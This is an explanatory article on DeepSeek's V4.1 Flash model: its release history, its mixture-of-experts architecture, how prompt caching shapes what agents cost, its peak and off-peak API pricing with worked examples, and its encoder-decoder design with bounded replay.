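# DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: the low-cost AI model released in September 2026

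## What did DeepSeek release, and which terms explain it?

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 10 September 2026. It takes text and images as input and produces text. DeepSeek sells access to it through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests. The company also publishes the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, for anyone to download. A model whose parameters are published this way has open weights, whether or not its training data is also public. DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use with very few conditions.

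Much of the attention went to one price, $0.003 per million tokens. DeepSeek bills by the token, a unit of text or image data that the model reads and writes, often a short word or a piece of a longer one. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, reported that the price applies only outside peak hours and only to input that DeepSeek's servers have already processed and still hold in a cache. Off-peak, new input costs 50 times that price, and output costs 200 times that price.

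DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), describes a model with 552 billion parameters in its backbone, the network that does the computing, and another 196 billion in a lookup memory called Engram. For each token, the model uses only 8 billion of the backbone's parameters while reading a prompt (prefill) and 16 billion while writing the answer (decode). Its context, everything it can take into account at once, holds up to one million tokens, or very roughly 750,000 English words.

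### From R1 to V4.1 Flash

DeepSeek is a company in Hangzhou. It became widely known outside China with R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, which it released on 20 January 2025. The company's release list (DeepSeek, 2026) shows earlier work on the themes of V4.1 Flash. DeepSeek introduced input caching on 2 August 2024, before R1. In September 2025 it released V3.2-Exp, an experimental model that handles long inputs more cheaply, and cut its API prices by more than half. According to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash转正，模型价格战继续*, the company's first funding round closed in June 2026, and Tencent put in about 10 billion yuan, becoming the largest outside investor in the round.

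The V4 family began in April 2026 with two models. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4*, gave their sizes on the day: 1.6 trillion parameters for Pro, of which 49 billion are active on a given token, and 284 billion for Flash, with 13 billion active. Both already had the one-million-token context and the MIT licence. The releases since then have come quickly, and their names are easy to confuse:

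- 24 April 2026: preview of V4, in the Pro and Flash sizes.
- 31 July: V4-Flash-0731, the official version of the smaller model. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* describes it as a new round of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) on the same architecture.
- 13 August: V4-Pro-0813, the official version of the larger one, with which DeepSeek promised much better performance as an agent, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek Releases Official V4 Pro Model as it Steps Up Expansion* (2026).
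- 8 September: trial of an intermediate version of V4.1 Flash in DeepSeek's own user group, a date that comes from 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash预计9月10日前后发布，性能全面超越V4 Pro* (2026).
- 10 September: release of V4.1 Flash.
- 17 October: Flash-1017, an update with new weights and the old architecture. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide for people who run the model on their own servers, recommends it over the September version, which the guide lists as 0909.

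DeepSeek (2026) introduced V4.1 Flash as "the smallest model in our new architecture family", but it has nearly twice as many backbone parameters as V4 Flash, released in April. It uses fewer parameters than V4 Flash to process each input token (8 billion compared with 13 billion) and more to generate each output token (16 billion compared with 13 billion).

DeepSeek has yet to release the larger V4.1 Pro. It referred to the model's launch in the September announcement, but the headlines collected in 鉅亨網's *#DeepSeek 新聞* up to 2 December mention neither V4.1 Pro nor any Flash version later than 1017. In the 6 December news roundup *AI周报|DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策；预测市场平台显示黄仁勋离职概率走高*, 郑 (2026) still described V4.1 Flash as the model serving DeepSeek's users on a large scale.

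In November, a developer ran his private set of 50 agent tasks on the model the API offered as V4 Pro. It passed 32, compared with 24 for V4-Pro-0813. 快科技's *期待已久的大的终于出现了* (2026) described this as a quiet test of V4.1 Pro and repeated a rumour that the launch was a week away. But DeepSeek had announced that it would send requests for V4 Pro to V4.1 Flash from 14 September. If that redirection was working in November, the developer may have measured Flash instead.

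### What the parameter counts mean

V4.1 Flash is a mixture of experts (MoE), meaning it uses only some of its parameters for each token, whereas the simplest language models use all of them. Each of its 40 layers contains 384 parallel sub-networks, called experts, plus one more that processes every token. In each layer, a router picks six of the 384, or one in 64, for each token. The choice varies by token and by layer, so most experts will probably be used over a long document.

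A token's active parameters are the ones it passes through. Their number roughly indicates how much arithmetic the token requires, and so how much chip time and electricity. V4.1 Flash has two active parameter counts because most prompt tokens go through only the first 20 of its 40 layers, while every token of the answer goes through all 40.

Neither count includes Engram, which consists of two very large tables. The model looks up rows in them using the last two, three and four tokens of the text as keys. A lookup takes almost no arithmetic, and the tables can stay in a server's ordinary memory instead of taking up room on the AI chip.

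A low active parameter count doesn't reduce the storage the model needs, because the router may pick any expert for the next token and all of them must be available. The download is about 511 gigabytes, according to vLLM, so although anyone may run the model, doing so in practice requires a server with several data-centre chips.

### One coding agent, three calls

DeepSeek built V4.1 Flash mainly for use as an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps, calling tools and rereading a growing record of its work. The model can only produce text, so it relies on a harness, the software that supplies its instructions and tools, carries out the actions it requests (such as opening files or running commands) and returns the results. DeepSeek makes its own harness, DeepSeek Harness, and V4.1 Flash also works in others, such as OpenCode.

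Suppose a programmer asks an agent to repair a failing test. The token counts that follow are invented round figures.

In the first call, the harness sends its standing instructions, a description of each tool, an outline of the code and the programmer's request, which total 20,000 tokens. DeepSeek's servers have not processed this text before, so the model must process all of it, a step called prefill. Prefill is fast for the amount of text involved because the whole prompt is available from the start, so the chips can process many tokens in parallel. For each token, the model computes a key and a value, which are both lists of numbers. When the model processes a later token, it uses the key to determine whether the earlier token is relevant, and draws on the value if it is. The KV cache stores these keys and values. Without it, the model would have to process the whole prompt again for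 every token it adds.

The model then writes its answer one token at a time, a stage called decode. To produce each new token, it reads the stored keys and values of the earlier ones. The answer here is 300 tokens long and contains a request for the harness to open a source file.

The model itself does not store the exchange, so for the second call the harness sends the entire record: the original 20,000 tokens, the 300 that the model wrote, and the 6,000 tokens of the file. The first 20,300 tokens are unchanged and the servers still hold their keys and values, so the servers load these instead of computing them again, which is called a cache hit. The 6,000 tokens of the file are a cache miss, meaning the model has to process them. It then generates 700 tokens, which contain a correction to the code and a command to run the tests.

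The harness makes the correction and runs the tests, which produce 3,000 tokens of output. It then sends the record to the model a third time. The record is now 30,000 tokens long, and only the test output is new. The tests pass, so the model writes a closing report of 500 tokens.

| Call | Input sent | From the cache | Read afresh | Written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 | 300 |
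| Second | 26,300 | 20,300 | 6,000 | 700 |
| Third | 30,000 | 27,000 | 3,000 | 500 |
| Total | 76,300 | 47,300 | 29,000 | 1,500 |

A cache hit requires the new input to begin with exactly the same tokens as the old one, because each token's keys and values depend on all the tokens before it. A change near the top of the record makes the stored state useless from that point on. If a harness wrote the current time into the first line of its instructions, almost all of the 27,000 cached tokens in the third call would become misses, billed at 50 times the price of hits.

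For a cache hit, the stored state must also still exist. While the model is answering, the main part of the KV cache sits in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast and scarce memory attached to an AI chip. DeepSeek cannot leave it there for every customer who might come back, so between calls it relies on a persistent cache, a copy on solid-state drives (SSDs) or in the server's ordinary memory. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, the main part of this copy is guaranteed to last at least 72 hours, so the programmer can resume the task the next morning and still get cache hits. A new task in the same harness may also get hits on the part of the standing instructions that stays the same.

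After three calls the agent has sent about 51 times as many tokens as it has written. The gap widens as the work goes on, because each call repeats all the earlier ones. If every call after the first adds 4,000 tokens of tool output and 500 tokens of the model's own writing, the total input over *n* calls is

20,000 × *n* + 4,500 × *n*(*n* − 1)/2

The second term grows with the square of the number of calls, while the output grows linearly. After 50 calls, the agent has sent 6.5 million tokens and written 25,000, a ratio of 260 to 1. Only 216,000 of the input tokens were processed afresh, and the remaining 97 per cent came from the cache.

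Real tasks are less regular. V4.1 Flash writes out its reasoning unless the user turns this off, and the reasoning counts as output, so 500 tokens a call may be far too few. Even with ten times as much output, the input would still be at least 26 times larger than the output. Some harnesses also replace a long record with a summary. This limits the growth, but the model has to process the summary from scratch because it is new text.

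Long inputs seem to be normal for this model. According to 郑, the speeds DeepSeek published in December for V4.1 Flash on Huawei's Ascend chips are for an average input of about 98,000 tokens. The agent in the example would reach that length at around its eighteenth call. DeepSeek says that charges for cache hits "often account for a large share of agent costs", even though each cached token is much cheaper than a new one.

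## Does V4.1 Flash cost less than one cent per million tokens?

It can, for a long agent session that runs outside peak hours and takes nearly all its input from the cache. A short chat costs about 40 times as much per token as such a session. DeepSeek charges three separate rates, so the average price depends on the mix of tokens in the work. Franzen gave the full list on the day of release, per million tokens:

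| | Off-peak | Peak |
|---|---|---|
| Input, cache hit | $0.003 | $0.006 |
| Input, cache miss | $0.15 | $0.30 |
| Output | $0.60 | $1.20 |

Only the cache-hit rates are below one cent per million tokens. No job gets the $0.003 rate on all its tokens, because the first call has to include uncached input and every call produces output.

### Peak hours follow the Chinese working day

DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* page defines peak hours as 01:00 to 04:00 and 06:00 to 10:00 UTC, Monday to Friday. In Beijing these are 9:00 to noon and 14:00 to 18:00, as TechNode's *DeepSeek to introduce peak and off-peak pricing for its API* (2026) reported. Peak hours cover 35 of the week's 168 hours. A customer's local peak hours depend on their time zone and, in Europe and the United States, also on the season, since China does not change its clocks.

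| City | Peak, winter | Peak, summer | Peak hours between 9:00 and 17:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 9:00–12:00, 14:00–18:00 | the same | 6 |
| London | 1:00–4:00, 6:00–10:00 | 2:00–5:00, 7:00–11:00 | 1 in winter, 2 in summer |
| Berlin, Paris | 2:00–5:00, 7:00–11:00 | 3:00–6:00, 8:00–12:00 | 2 in winter, 3 in summer |
| New York | 20:00–23:00, 1:00–5:00 | 21:00–24:00, 2:00–6:00 | 0 |
| San Francisco | 17:00–20:00, 22:00–2:00 | 18:00–21:00, 23:00–3:00 | 0 |

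An office in Beijing pays double the off-peak rate for everything except what it runs over lunch. An office in Berlin pays double for part of the morning and can put off large jobs until noon. American offices pay off-peak rates all day but can pay peak rates in the evening, because DeepSeek's Monday morning peak begins on Sunday evening in the United States. Friday evening there is off-peak because it is already Saturday in Beijing.

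An agent that works at a steady rate all week, day and night, pays on average 21 per cent more than the off-peak price.

DeepSeek says it varies its prices by the hour to balance demand. It needs enough chips for its busiest hours, and those chips are partly idle for the rest of the week unless customers move work to quieter times. DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek V4 introduces utility-style AI pricing* (2026) compared the scheme to how electricity markets and cloud computing companies manage their capacity. When that article appeared on 1 July, DeepSeek planned to start the scheme in mid-July with the official version of V4, but it waited until 17 August.

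DeepSeek had varied its prices by time of day before. An older version of its *Models & Pricing*, from the time of V3 and R1, lists discounts of 50 per cent on V3 and 75 per cent on R1 between 16:30 and 00:30 UTC, which is night and early morning in China. Those discounts applied for eight hours a day, whereas since August the lower price has applied most of the time.

DeepSeek has narrowed the peak twice since then. At first it applied every day of the week, but from Sunday 23 August DeepSeek billed weekends as off-peak. On 19 September it clarified that Chinese public holidays are off-peak all day, as are the weekend days that people in China work to make up for a long holiday, according to 金融界's *DeepSeek发布API峰谷时间说明，调休上班周末及中国法定节假日全天均按空闲时段计费* (2026). Customers abroad therefore pay off-peak prices on some ordinary weekdays too. This autumn's Mid-Autumn Festival and National Day holidays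 covered six weekdays, which removed 42 peak hours.

### A bill for 100 calls

Take an agent that makes 100 calls in one session. Suppose that in an average call it resends 200,000 tokens that DeepSeek's servers still hold, adds 2,000 new ones and writes 1,000. (These are invented round figures again.) Over the session that makes 20 million cached tokens, 0.2 million new ones and 0.1 million tokens of output. Off-peak, the bill is

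20 × $0.003 + 0.2 × $0.15 + 0.1 × $0.60 = $0.06 + $0.03 + $0.06 = $0.15

for 20.3 million tokens, or about $0.0074 per million. So this session does cost less than one cent per million tokens. During peak hours it costs $0.30, or about 1.5 cents per million, and the claim fails. For a company that spread many such sessions evenly over the week, the average would be about 0.9 cents.

Output makes up half a per cent of the tokens in this bill but 40 per cent of the cost, and new input makes up another 1 per cent of the tokens and 20 per cent of the cost. The average cost is therefore sensitive to small changes. If one call misses the cache altogether, its 200,000 resent tokens add about three cents, a fifth of the whole bill. Two such calls in 100 put the average above one cent per million tokens.

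The same tokens would cost far more on Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the three larger models Franzen used for comparison. The rates are per million tokens, as the companies listed them in September.

| Model | Cache hit | Cache miss | Output | Bill for 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4.1 Flash, off-peak | $0.003 | $0.15 | $0.60 | $0.15 |
| Kimi K3 | $0.30 | $3 | $15 | $8.10 |
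| GPT-5.6 Sol | $0.40 | $4 | $20 | $10.80 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $0.50 | $5 | $25 | $13.50 |

The bills for the other three models are 54, 72 and 90 times as high, or half those multiples if V4.1 Flash is billed at peak rates. These figures leave out any fee for writing text to the cache, which would raise the other models' bills. DeepSeek caches automatically and lists no such fee. The comparison also assumes that every model completes the job and that all of them need the same number of calls and tokens, which is unlikely.

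Much of the gap comes from the cache discount. DeepSeek charges a fiftieth of its normal input rate for a cache hit, while the other three companies charge a tenth of theirs. If DeepSeek also charged a tenth, its cache-hit rate would be $0.015, the session would cost $0.39, and the average would be nearly two cents per million tokens.

In Franzen's own example, which relies even more heavily on the cache, an agent reuses a 500,000-token prefix in 100 requests. It reads 50 million cached tokens, which cost $0.15 on V4.1 Flash off-peak and between $15 and $25 on the other three. Those figures cover only the cache hits, but adding the new input and output from the session above would bring the V4.1 Flash total to $0.24, still less than half a cent per million tokens.

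### A short chat

Suppose someone sends a question of 1,000 uncached tokens and gets an answer of 500. Off-peak, the input costs $0.00015 and the output $0.0003. The total is $0.00045 for 1,500 tokens, or $0.30 per million, which is 30 times the claimed one cent and 100 times the advertised $0.003. At peak, the same exchange costs $0.60 per million.

Reasoning raises the average price further. If the model writes 3,000 tokens of reasoning before the same answer, the chat averages $0.50 per million tokens off-peak. A dollar still pays for more than 2,000 chats without reasoning.

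V4.1 Flash is not the cheapest model for work like this on Franzen's list, which ranks models by the sum of their cache-miss and output rates. The 1,500-token chat would cost a little over half as much with Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 Flash, which is priced at $0.10 for input and $0.30 for output. Meta's "Contributor" rate for its Muse Spark models is lower still.

### When the average falls below one cent

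The condition follows from the three rates. Off-peak, a million cached tokens cost 0.3 cents, which is 0.7 cents under the limit. A million new input tokens cost 15 cents, or 14 over, and a million output tokens cost 60 cents, or 59 over. The savings on the cached tokens have to outweigh the excess on the others. If *H* is the number of cached tokens, *M* the number of new input tokens and *O* the number of output tokens, the average is below one cent when

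0.7 × *H* > 14 × *M* + 59 × *O*

Dividing by 0.7 gives

*H* > 20 × *M* + 84.3 × *O*

To average one cent per million tokens, a session needs 20 cached tokens for each new input token and about 84 for each output token. The session of 100 calls therefore needs 12.4 million cached tokens, and it has 20 million. At peak rates, the ratios rise to 72.5 and 297.5, so the same session would need 44 million.

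Whether a job meets the condition therefore depends on how much output it produces as well as its cache hit rate. In the 100-call session, at least 97.2 per cent of the input must come from the cache. With twice as much output, the figure would rise to 99.2 per cent, and with three times as much, no hit rate would be high enough.

The coding agent from the previous section needs a long session to average less than one cent per million tokens. Its first three calls cost about half a cent in total, or 6.9 cents per million tokens, because it had not yet reread much. If each further call adds 4,000 tokens of tool output and 500 of the model's own writing, the average falls to 1.01 cents after 50 calls and drops below one cent at the 52nd, when the record is about 250,000 tokens long. At peak rates, the agent would need 192 calls to get below one cent.

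If the agent instead wrote 5,000 tokens per call, including reasoning, and all of them stayed in the record, the average would not fall below one cent until the 110th call. By then the record would be just over one million tokens and would fill the model's context. An agent that reasons at length may therefore never reach the claimed price, even if its cache works perfectly.

A chat can also, in principle, average less than one cent per million tokens, because each message resends the conversation so far. If each exchange adds 1,000 new input tokens and 500 output tokens, this would take 84 exchanges.

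To work out its own average cost per million tokens, a company needs to count its cached input, new input and output tokens. Many companies probably don't keep these counts. In July, VentureBeat, Franzen's publication, surveyed 170 companies with more than 100 employees, and only 47 per cent said they rigorously track what they spend on AI computing and what they get for it.

### Prices since April

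On 9 September, the day before the release, DeepSeek announced new prices for its Flash models, and headlines reported a cut of up to 60 per cent. Of the three rates, only the one for cached tokens fell that much. According to 第一财经's *DeepSeek官宣降价，最高降幅60%* (2026), the off-peak price per million tokens fell from 0.05 to 0.02 yuan for cached tokens, from 1.5 to 1 yuan for new input, and from 4.5 to 4 yuan for output, a cut of 11 per cent.

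But DeepSeek had raised all three rates less than a month before. The September cut returned the two input rates to their earlier levels outside peak hours, but left output at twice its price before the increase. 第一财经 called the cut a partial reversal of the August increase.

In dollars, the rates for DeepSeek's Flash models have been as follows. The last column applies them to the session of 100 calls.

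| In force | Hours | Cache hit | Cache miss | Output | Bill for 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 to 26 April | all | $0.028 | $0.14 | $0.28 | $0.62 |
| 26 April to 16 August, so also in July | all | $0.0028 | $0.14 | $0.28 | $0.11 |
| From 17 August | off-peak | $0.007 | $0.22 | $0.66 | $0.25 |
| | peak | $0.014 | $0.44 | $1.32 | $0.50 |
| From 10 September | off-peak | $0.003 | $0.15 | $0.60 | $0.15 |
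| | peak | $0.006 | $0.30 | $1.20 | $0.30 |

The rates for late April to August come from DeepSeek's page for developers, and those from 17 August come from its *Models & Pricing*. The release of the official version of V4 Flash in July did not change the earlier rates. 北京商报's *闲时最高涨5倍 DeepSeek告别“极致性价比”* (2026) noted in August that it still cost the same as the April preview, at 0.02 yuan for cached input, 1 yuan for new input and 2 yuan for output.

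Sources give different cache-hit prices for the spring because DeepSeek cut the price two days after the launch. Super Jarvis, in *DeepSeek V4 Price*, and the software company Apidog put it at $0.028, while DeepSeek's own page lists $0.0028. On 26 April, DeepSeek announced in a post quoted by TechNews (2026) that cache hits on all its models would cost "just 1/10th of the original price" with immediate effect. The Next Web's *DeepSeek cuts V4-Pro prices by 75%* (2026) reported the same cut. The higher price therefore applied for about two days, and the lower one for the rest of the spring.

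V4 Pro's prices support this. Apidog listed its cache-hit rate as $0.145. Dividing that by ten and then applying the 75 per cent discount DeepSeek was offering on V4 Pro at the time gives $0.003625, the rate on DeepSeek's page. The yuan price is also consistent, since 0.02 yuan was worth about $0.0028.

In dollars, every September rate is higher than its spring equivalent. The two input rates are about 7 per cent higher off-peak, probably because of the exchange rate, since the yuan prices are identical. Currency and rounding also explain why the dollar table in *DeepSeek v4.1 Flash is here with a new price* shows a September cut of 57 per cent in the cache-hit rate instead of 60. The output rate rose in both currencies, from $0.28 to $0.60 and from 2 yuan to 4. At peak, output costs more than four times what it did in spring.

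How much a customer saved in September depended on the work. The 100-call session became 40 per cent cheaper than in August. A developer cited by 第一财经 gave the same estimate, based on their own agent. In an example from another 金融界 article, the price of a job with much more output (one million input tokens, 80 per cent of them cached, and 200,000 output tokens) fell by only 18 per cent, from 1.24 yuan to about 1.02. The 1,500-token chat also became 18 per cent cheaper.

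Off-peak, the session costs 34 per cent more than it did in spring, and the chat costs 61 per cent more. From late April to mid-August, the session cost an average of 0.55 cents per million tokens on V4 Flash at any hour. The August increase raised this to 1.2 cents off-peak, and it fell back below one cent in September. Before the August increase, V4 Flash was thus further below one cent than V4.1 Flash is, though the two models may need different numbers of tokens for the same task.

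Customers who had been using V4 Pro saved the most. From 17 August, the session of 100 calls cost them $0.77 off-peak. From 14 September, it should cost $0.15, because DeepSeek planned to send their requests to V4.1 Flash and charge the Flash rates. That is less than the $0.25 they paid in spring with the discount. 金融界 still listed separate V4 Pro rates on 19 September, but its listing may have been out of date.

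### The current price

The September rates appear to still apply. DeepSeek's announcement of Flash-1017 on 17 October mentions no change in token prices, and Yotta Labs (2026), a company that sells access to other DeepSeek models, confirmed two days later that the new version cost the same as the old one. The only later entry in DeepSeek's list of announcements, dated 13 November, is for a set of services that includes web search and speech recognition. However, the list does not include every price change, since it omits the cut of 26 April.

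The most recent figures come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many hosts. overfeed.news' *DeepSeek AI Updates Pricing for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 Amid Official Release* (2026), which tracks OpenRouter's listings, recorded Flash-1017 at $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens on 26 November, the same as DeepSeek's off-peak rates. Two days earlier the listing had dropped to $0.03 and $0.20. It probably follows whichever host OpenRouter puts first, so a match on one day does little to confirm DeepSeek's rates.

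In October, DeepSeek opened its web search and page-fetching services to all developers, with a new charge of $0.75 per 1,000 calls for each service. Searches that an agent ran through DeepSeek's servers in some harnesses were free until the end of that month. One search costs $0.00075, the same as 250,000 cached tokens off-peak. If the agent in the 100-call session searched the web once in every call, the bill would rise by half, to about $0.23, and the average cost would be 1.1 cents per million tokens.

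## How does the model halve the work of reading a prompt?

The model sends most of the prompt through only the first 20 of its 40 layers. DeepSeek calls this design the Causal Encoder-Decoder (CED). The first 20 layers are the encoder, which reads the prompt, and the last 20 are the decoder, which mostly works on the answer. "Causal" means that each token can draw only on the tokens before it. The saving applies only to new input, because cached input skips nearly all of this work anyway and answers still need all 40 layers.

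### Why prompts normally go through every layer

The model represents each token as a list of numbers called its hidden state, which is 5,120 numbers long in V4.1 Flash. Each layer updates the list by using attention to mix in information from earlier tokens and by sending the token through the layer's experts. After the last layer, the model uses the result to predict the next token.

To begin its answer, a model needs this final result for only the last token in the prompt. But in an ordinary 40-layer model, the other prompt tokens have to go through the layers too. Each layer computes keys and values from the hidden states that reach it, and the answer's tokens use these when they pass through the same layer. Layer 40 can't produce its keys and values for a prompt token until that token has gone through layers 1 to 39.

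CED removes this dependency for long-range attention, the kind that covers the whole context. The decoder's long-range keys and values come from the output of layer 20 instead of from the decoder's own hidden states. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* gives the rule as

*C*(*l*) = *H*(*L*/2) × *W*ᴷⱽ(*l*) and *Z*(*l*) = *H*(*L*/2) × *W*ᶻ(*l*), for *l* > *L*/2

Here *l* is the number of a decoder layer, *L* is the total number of layers (40), and *H*(*L*/2) is the output of layer 20. Multiplying this output by *W*ᴷⱽ(*l*), a grid of weights learned in training, gives *C*(*l*), the entries that serve as keys and values. *Z*(*l*) sets how much each token contributes when the model merges the entries of neighbouring tokens. V4.1 Flash merges entries in its encoder but not in its decoder.

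An ordinary model would use the layer's own hidden state instead of *H*(*L*/2). Using *H*(*L*/2) lets a prompt token stop at layer 20, and computing the decoder's long-range keys and values for that token takes only a multiplication. The rule allows different weights in each decoder layer, but V4.1 Flash applies it only in layer 21. The other 19 decoder layers reuse the result under CSA2, the model's attention method.

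To compare costs, count one step each time one token goes through one layer. For a prompt of *N* tokens, an ordinary model takes *N* × *L* steps. CED takes

*N* × *L*/2 + 128 × *L*/2

The second term covers the last 128 prompt tokens, which also go through the decoder, for reasons explained below. For a prompt of 100,000 tokens, the total falls from 4 million steps to 2,002,560.

The number of steps is only a rough measure of the work, because a layer's attention takes longer when there are more earlier tokens to search. With ordinary attention, this part of the work grows with the square of the prompt's length. Applying Tirmazi's (2026) result from *Context Compaction for World Models* to 40 layers, CED reduces attention work from the order of 40 × *N*² to 20 × *N*² + 20 × *N*, so it roughly halves this part as well.

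### What CED changes in YOCO

DeepSeek based CED on YOCO, a design that Sun, Dong and colleagues (2024) at Microsoft Research and Tsinghua University introduced in *You Only Cache Once*. YOCO also divides the layers into two halves. The lower half uses only efficient forms of attention that need a fixed amount of memory, such as a sliding window over recent tokens. The upper layers all share a single set of keys and values computed from the lower half's output. The model can stop processing prompt tokens halfway through the layers "without changing the final output", because the upper layers store nothing else about them.

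Sun and colleagues reported that YOCO cut the time to read a prompt of 512,000 tokens from 180 seconds to less than 6. Skipping half the layers would make reading only about twice as fast. Most of the remaining speedup probably comes from the attention in the lower half, where computation grows only in proportion to the prompt's length.

DeepSeek gave up some of that speed by putting long-range attention in the encoder. The first two layers of V4.1 Flash use only the sliding window. The other 18 encoder layers can draw on the whole prompt, so the output of layer 20 can reflect several rounds of searching through distant text.

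CED's decoder layers have their own sliding window in addition to the long-range keys and values they get from the encoder. This change complicates prefill because the upper half then stores additional information about the prompt.

### The decoder's missing window

Sliding-window attention (SWA) limits a layer to the most recent tokens, 128 in this model. Each decoder layer computes the keys and values for its window from its own hidden states. A prompt token that stopped at layer 20 has no hidden states in the decoder layers, so it has no keys and values there either. But the first tokens of the answer need the keys and values of the 128 tokens just before them.

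Sending those 128 tokens through the decoder doesn't reproduce the missing state exactly. In a full pass, each of them would also have attended to the tokens in its own window in layer 39, so an exact result requires correct values for roughly another 128 tokens there. The same applies to every layer below it, down to the start of the decoder. Over 20 layers, the range grows to 20 × 128 = 2,560 tokens.

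DeepSeek uses only the last 128 tokens of the prompt and accepts an approximation, which it calls Decoder SWA Bounded Replay. The servers run the layer-20 outputs of those tokens through the decoder as if the window contained nothing earlier. Within the window, the first token can attend only to itself, the second to itself and the one before it, and only the last to all 128. Their long-range attention still covers the whole prompt. The approximate entries drop out of the window once the model has written 128 tokens of its answer, but they have already influenced those tokens.

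Suppose an agent runs a command that returns 500 tokens, and the long record before them is in the cache. The work of reading the new tokens is:

- In an ordinary model, 500 × 40 = 20,000 steps.
- In CED with exact replay, 500 × 20 + 2,560 × 20 = 61,200 steps.
- In CED with bounded replay, 500 × 20 + 128 × 20 = 12,560 steps.

With exact replay, CED would triple the work in this case. The figure of 61,200 is approximate. The upper decoder layers need fewer of the replayed tokens than the lower ones, so a careful implementation could skip about half of the replay, leaving about 34,000 steps. The count also assumes that layer-20 outputs are available for all 2,560 tokens, but 2,060 of these belong to the cached part of the prompt, and the encoder would have to process them again unless the servers had stored its outputs.

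The saving depends on how much new text there is. The other two rows of this table use the new input from the first and third calls of the coding agent described earlier.

| New tokens | Ordinary model | CED, exact replay | CED, bounded replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20,000 | 61,200 | 12,560 |
| 3,000 | 120,000 | 111,200 | 62,560 |
| 20,000 | 800,000 | 451,200 | 402,560 |

Exact replay saves work only when a request contains more than 2,560 new tokens, and many agent calls contain fewer. Bounded replay lowers the threshold to 128 tokens. It saves 37 per cent of the steps at 500 new tokens and 48 per cent at 3,000.

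Measured gains are smaller than expected from the step counts. LMSYS, which develops the SGLang program for running language models on servers, tested decoder replay with batches of eight 8,000-token prompts (LMSYS, 2026). Replay raised prefill throughput by a factor of 1.56 on eight Nvidia H200 chips and 1.37 on four GB300 chips. If the comparison was with a full pass through all 40 layers, the expected factor based on step count would be almost 2. Tirmazi also found a factor of about 1.5, in much smaller models. Some of the prefill time probably goes on work that CED doesn't reduce.

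### When the encoder's window has expired

The encoder layers also have sliding windows, and an agent's next call needs their state as well as the long-range keys and values. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report on the previous models, describes three options. The servers could store the window state of every token, although a later request would read only the last 128 tokens' worth. They could save the state at regular intervals, or save none of it and recompute it when needed.

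For V4, DeepSeek stored the state only at the end of each prompt and each answer, but it still took up nearly half of the persistent cache. DeepSeek also found that most of the stored state was useful for only a few minutes, until the next call of the same session. Recomputing it exactly required too much computation because, as in the decoder, the number of tokens to replay grows with every layer.

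V4.1 Flash's servers keep the encoder's window state in a pool that takes up 10 per cent of each machine's ordinary memory, and delete it after a few minutes. When a programmer resumes a task the next morning, the long-range keys and values are still in the persistent cache, but the window state is gone.

In that case, the servers use Encoder SWA Bounded Replay. They run the last 128 tokens of the cached text through the encoder again, together with the new input. This replay produces only new window state for those tokens, and the servers keep the long-range keys and values they already had for them. With 500 new tokens, the replay adds 128 × 20 = 2,560 steps, for a total of 15,120, which is still about a quarter fewer than the 20,000 an ordinary model would need with its cache complete.

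Errors from an encoder replay last longer than errors in the decoder. DeepSeek uses the decoder's approximate state only to write the current answer and never caches it. After an encoder replay, the servers use approximate window state to process the new input, then cache the resulting long-range keys and values, which later calls can reuse for days. These entries also depend on where the cached part of the prompt ended, so the same prompt can produce slightly different entries on different occasions.

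### Does the approximation make the answers worse?

DeepSeek calls the effect of decoder replay on the quality of responses "negligible" and says encoder replay "barely compromises" it, but doesn't compare scores with and without replay when describing either method. It also simulated decoder replay during post-training, the later stage of training in which a model learns to reason and work as an agent, so that the model could adapt to the approximation. It doesn't mention doing the same for encoder replay.

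One reason to expect a small effect is that the replayed tokens can still reach the whole prompt through long-range attention. DeepSeek also cites Chen and colleagues (2025), who found that stacked sliding windows in practice draw on a much shorter stretch of text than the theoretical maximum, which is 2,560 tokens here.

LMSYS provided one direct comparison, using problems from AIME 2026, an American mathematics competition. The model got 453 of 480 attempts right both with and without decoder replay. But AIME problems are usually only a paragraph long, so the last 128 tokens cover most or all of the prompt, and replay changes little or nothing. A test on long agent records with many interruptions would be more informative. LMSYS calls bounded replay an approximation "whose quality must be evaluated empirically", and SGLang leaves both forms off by default.

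DeepSeek also warns that the approximate reconstruction of window state may cause problems in "untested boundary cases", although it saw no systematic loss of ability in its internal tests. It plans more tests of what happens when a session resumes from the cache.

vLLM's guide says that decoder replay is now on by default on AMD chips, but versions for those chips from before 13 October crashed the first time a request reused cached text. The cause was a missing limit on the replay window. SGLang leaves replay off by default, so two hosts that run the same weights may not give exactly the same answers.

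Two papers on a different family of models present other ways to handle the problem. Some layers in those models keep a running summary of all earlier text instead of a window, and a server has to rebuild the summary when it resumes from a cache. *FrontierReplay* (2026) describes a method that saves the inputs to these layers and recalculates only the summary. The result is bit-for-bit identical to that of a full pass, and ordinary prefill takes 5.8 to 36.9 times as much work per token as replay, depending on the model.

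The method in *Just Let Linear States Forget the Distant Past* (2026) is also approximate, but it stores a starting point for each group of layers so that errors cannot build up from one group to the next. DeepSeek's replay needs no stored window state, but an error in one layer can carry over into all the layers above it.

### What later research found about CED

DeepSeek says CED performs about as well as an ordinary design. The published scores of V4.1 Flash aren't enough to confirm this, because the model also differs from V4 Flash in size, training data and attention method. Researchers outside DeepSeek have since trained small models to isolate the effect of CED.

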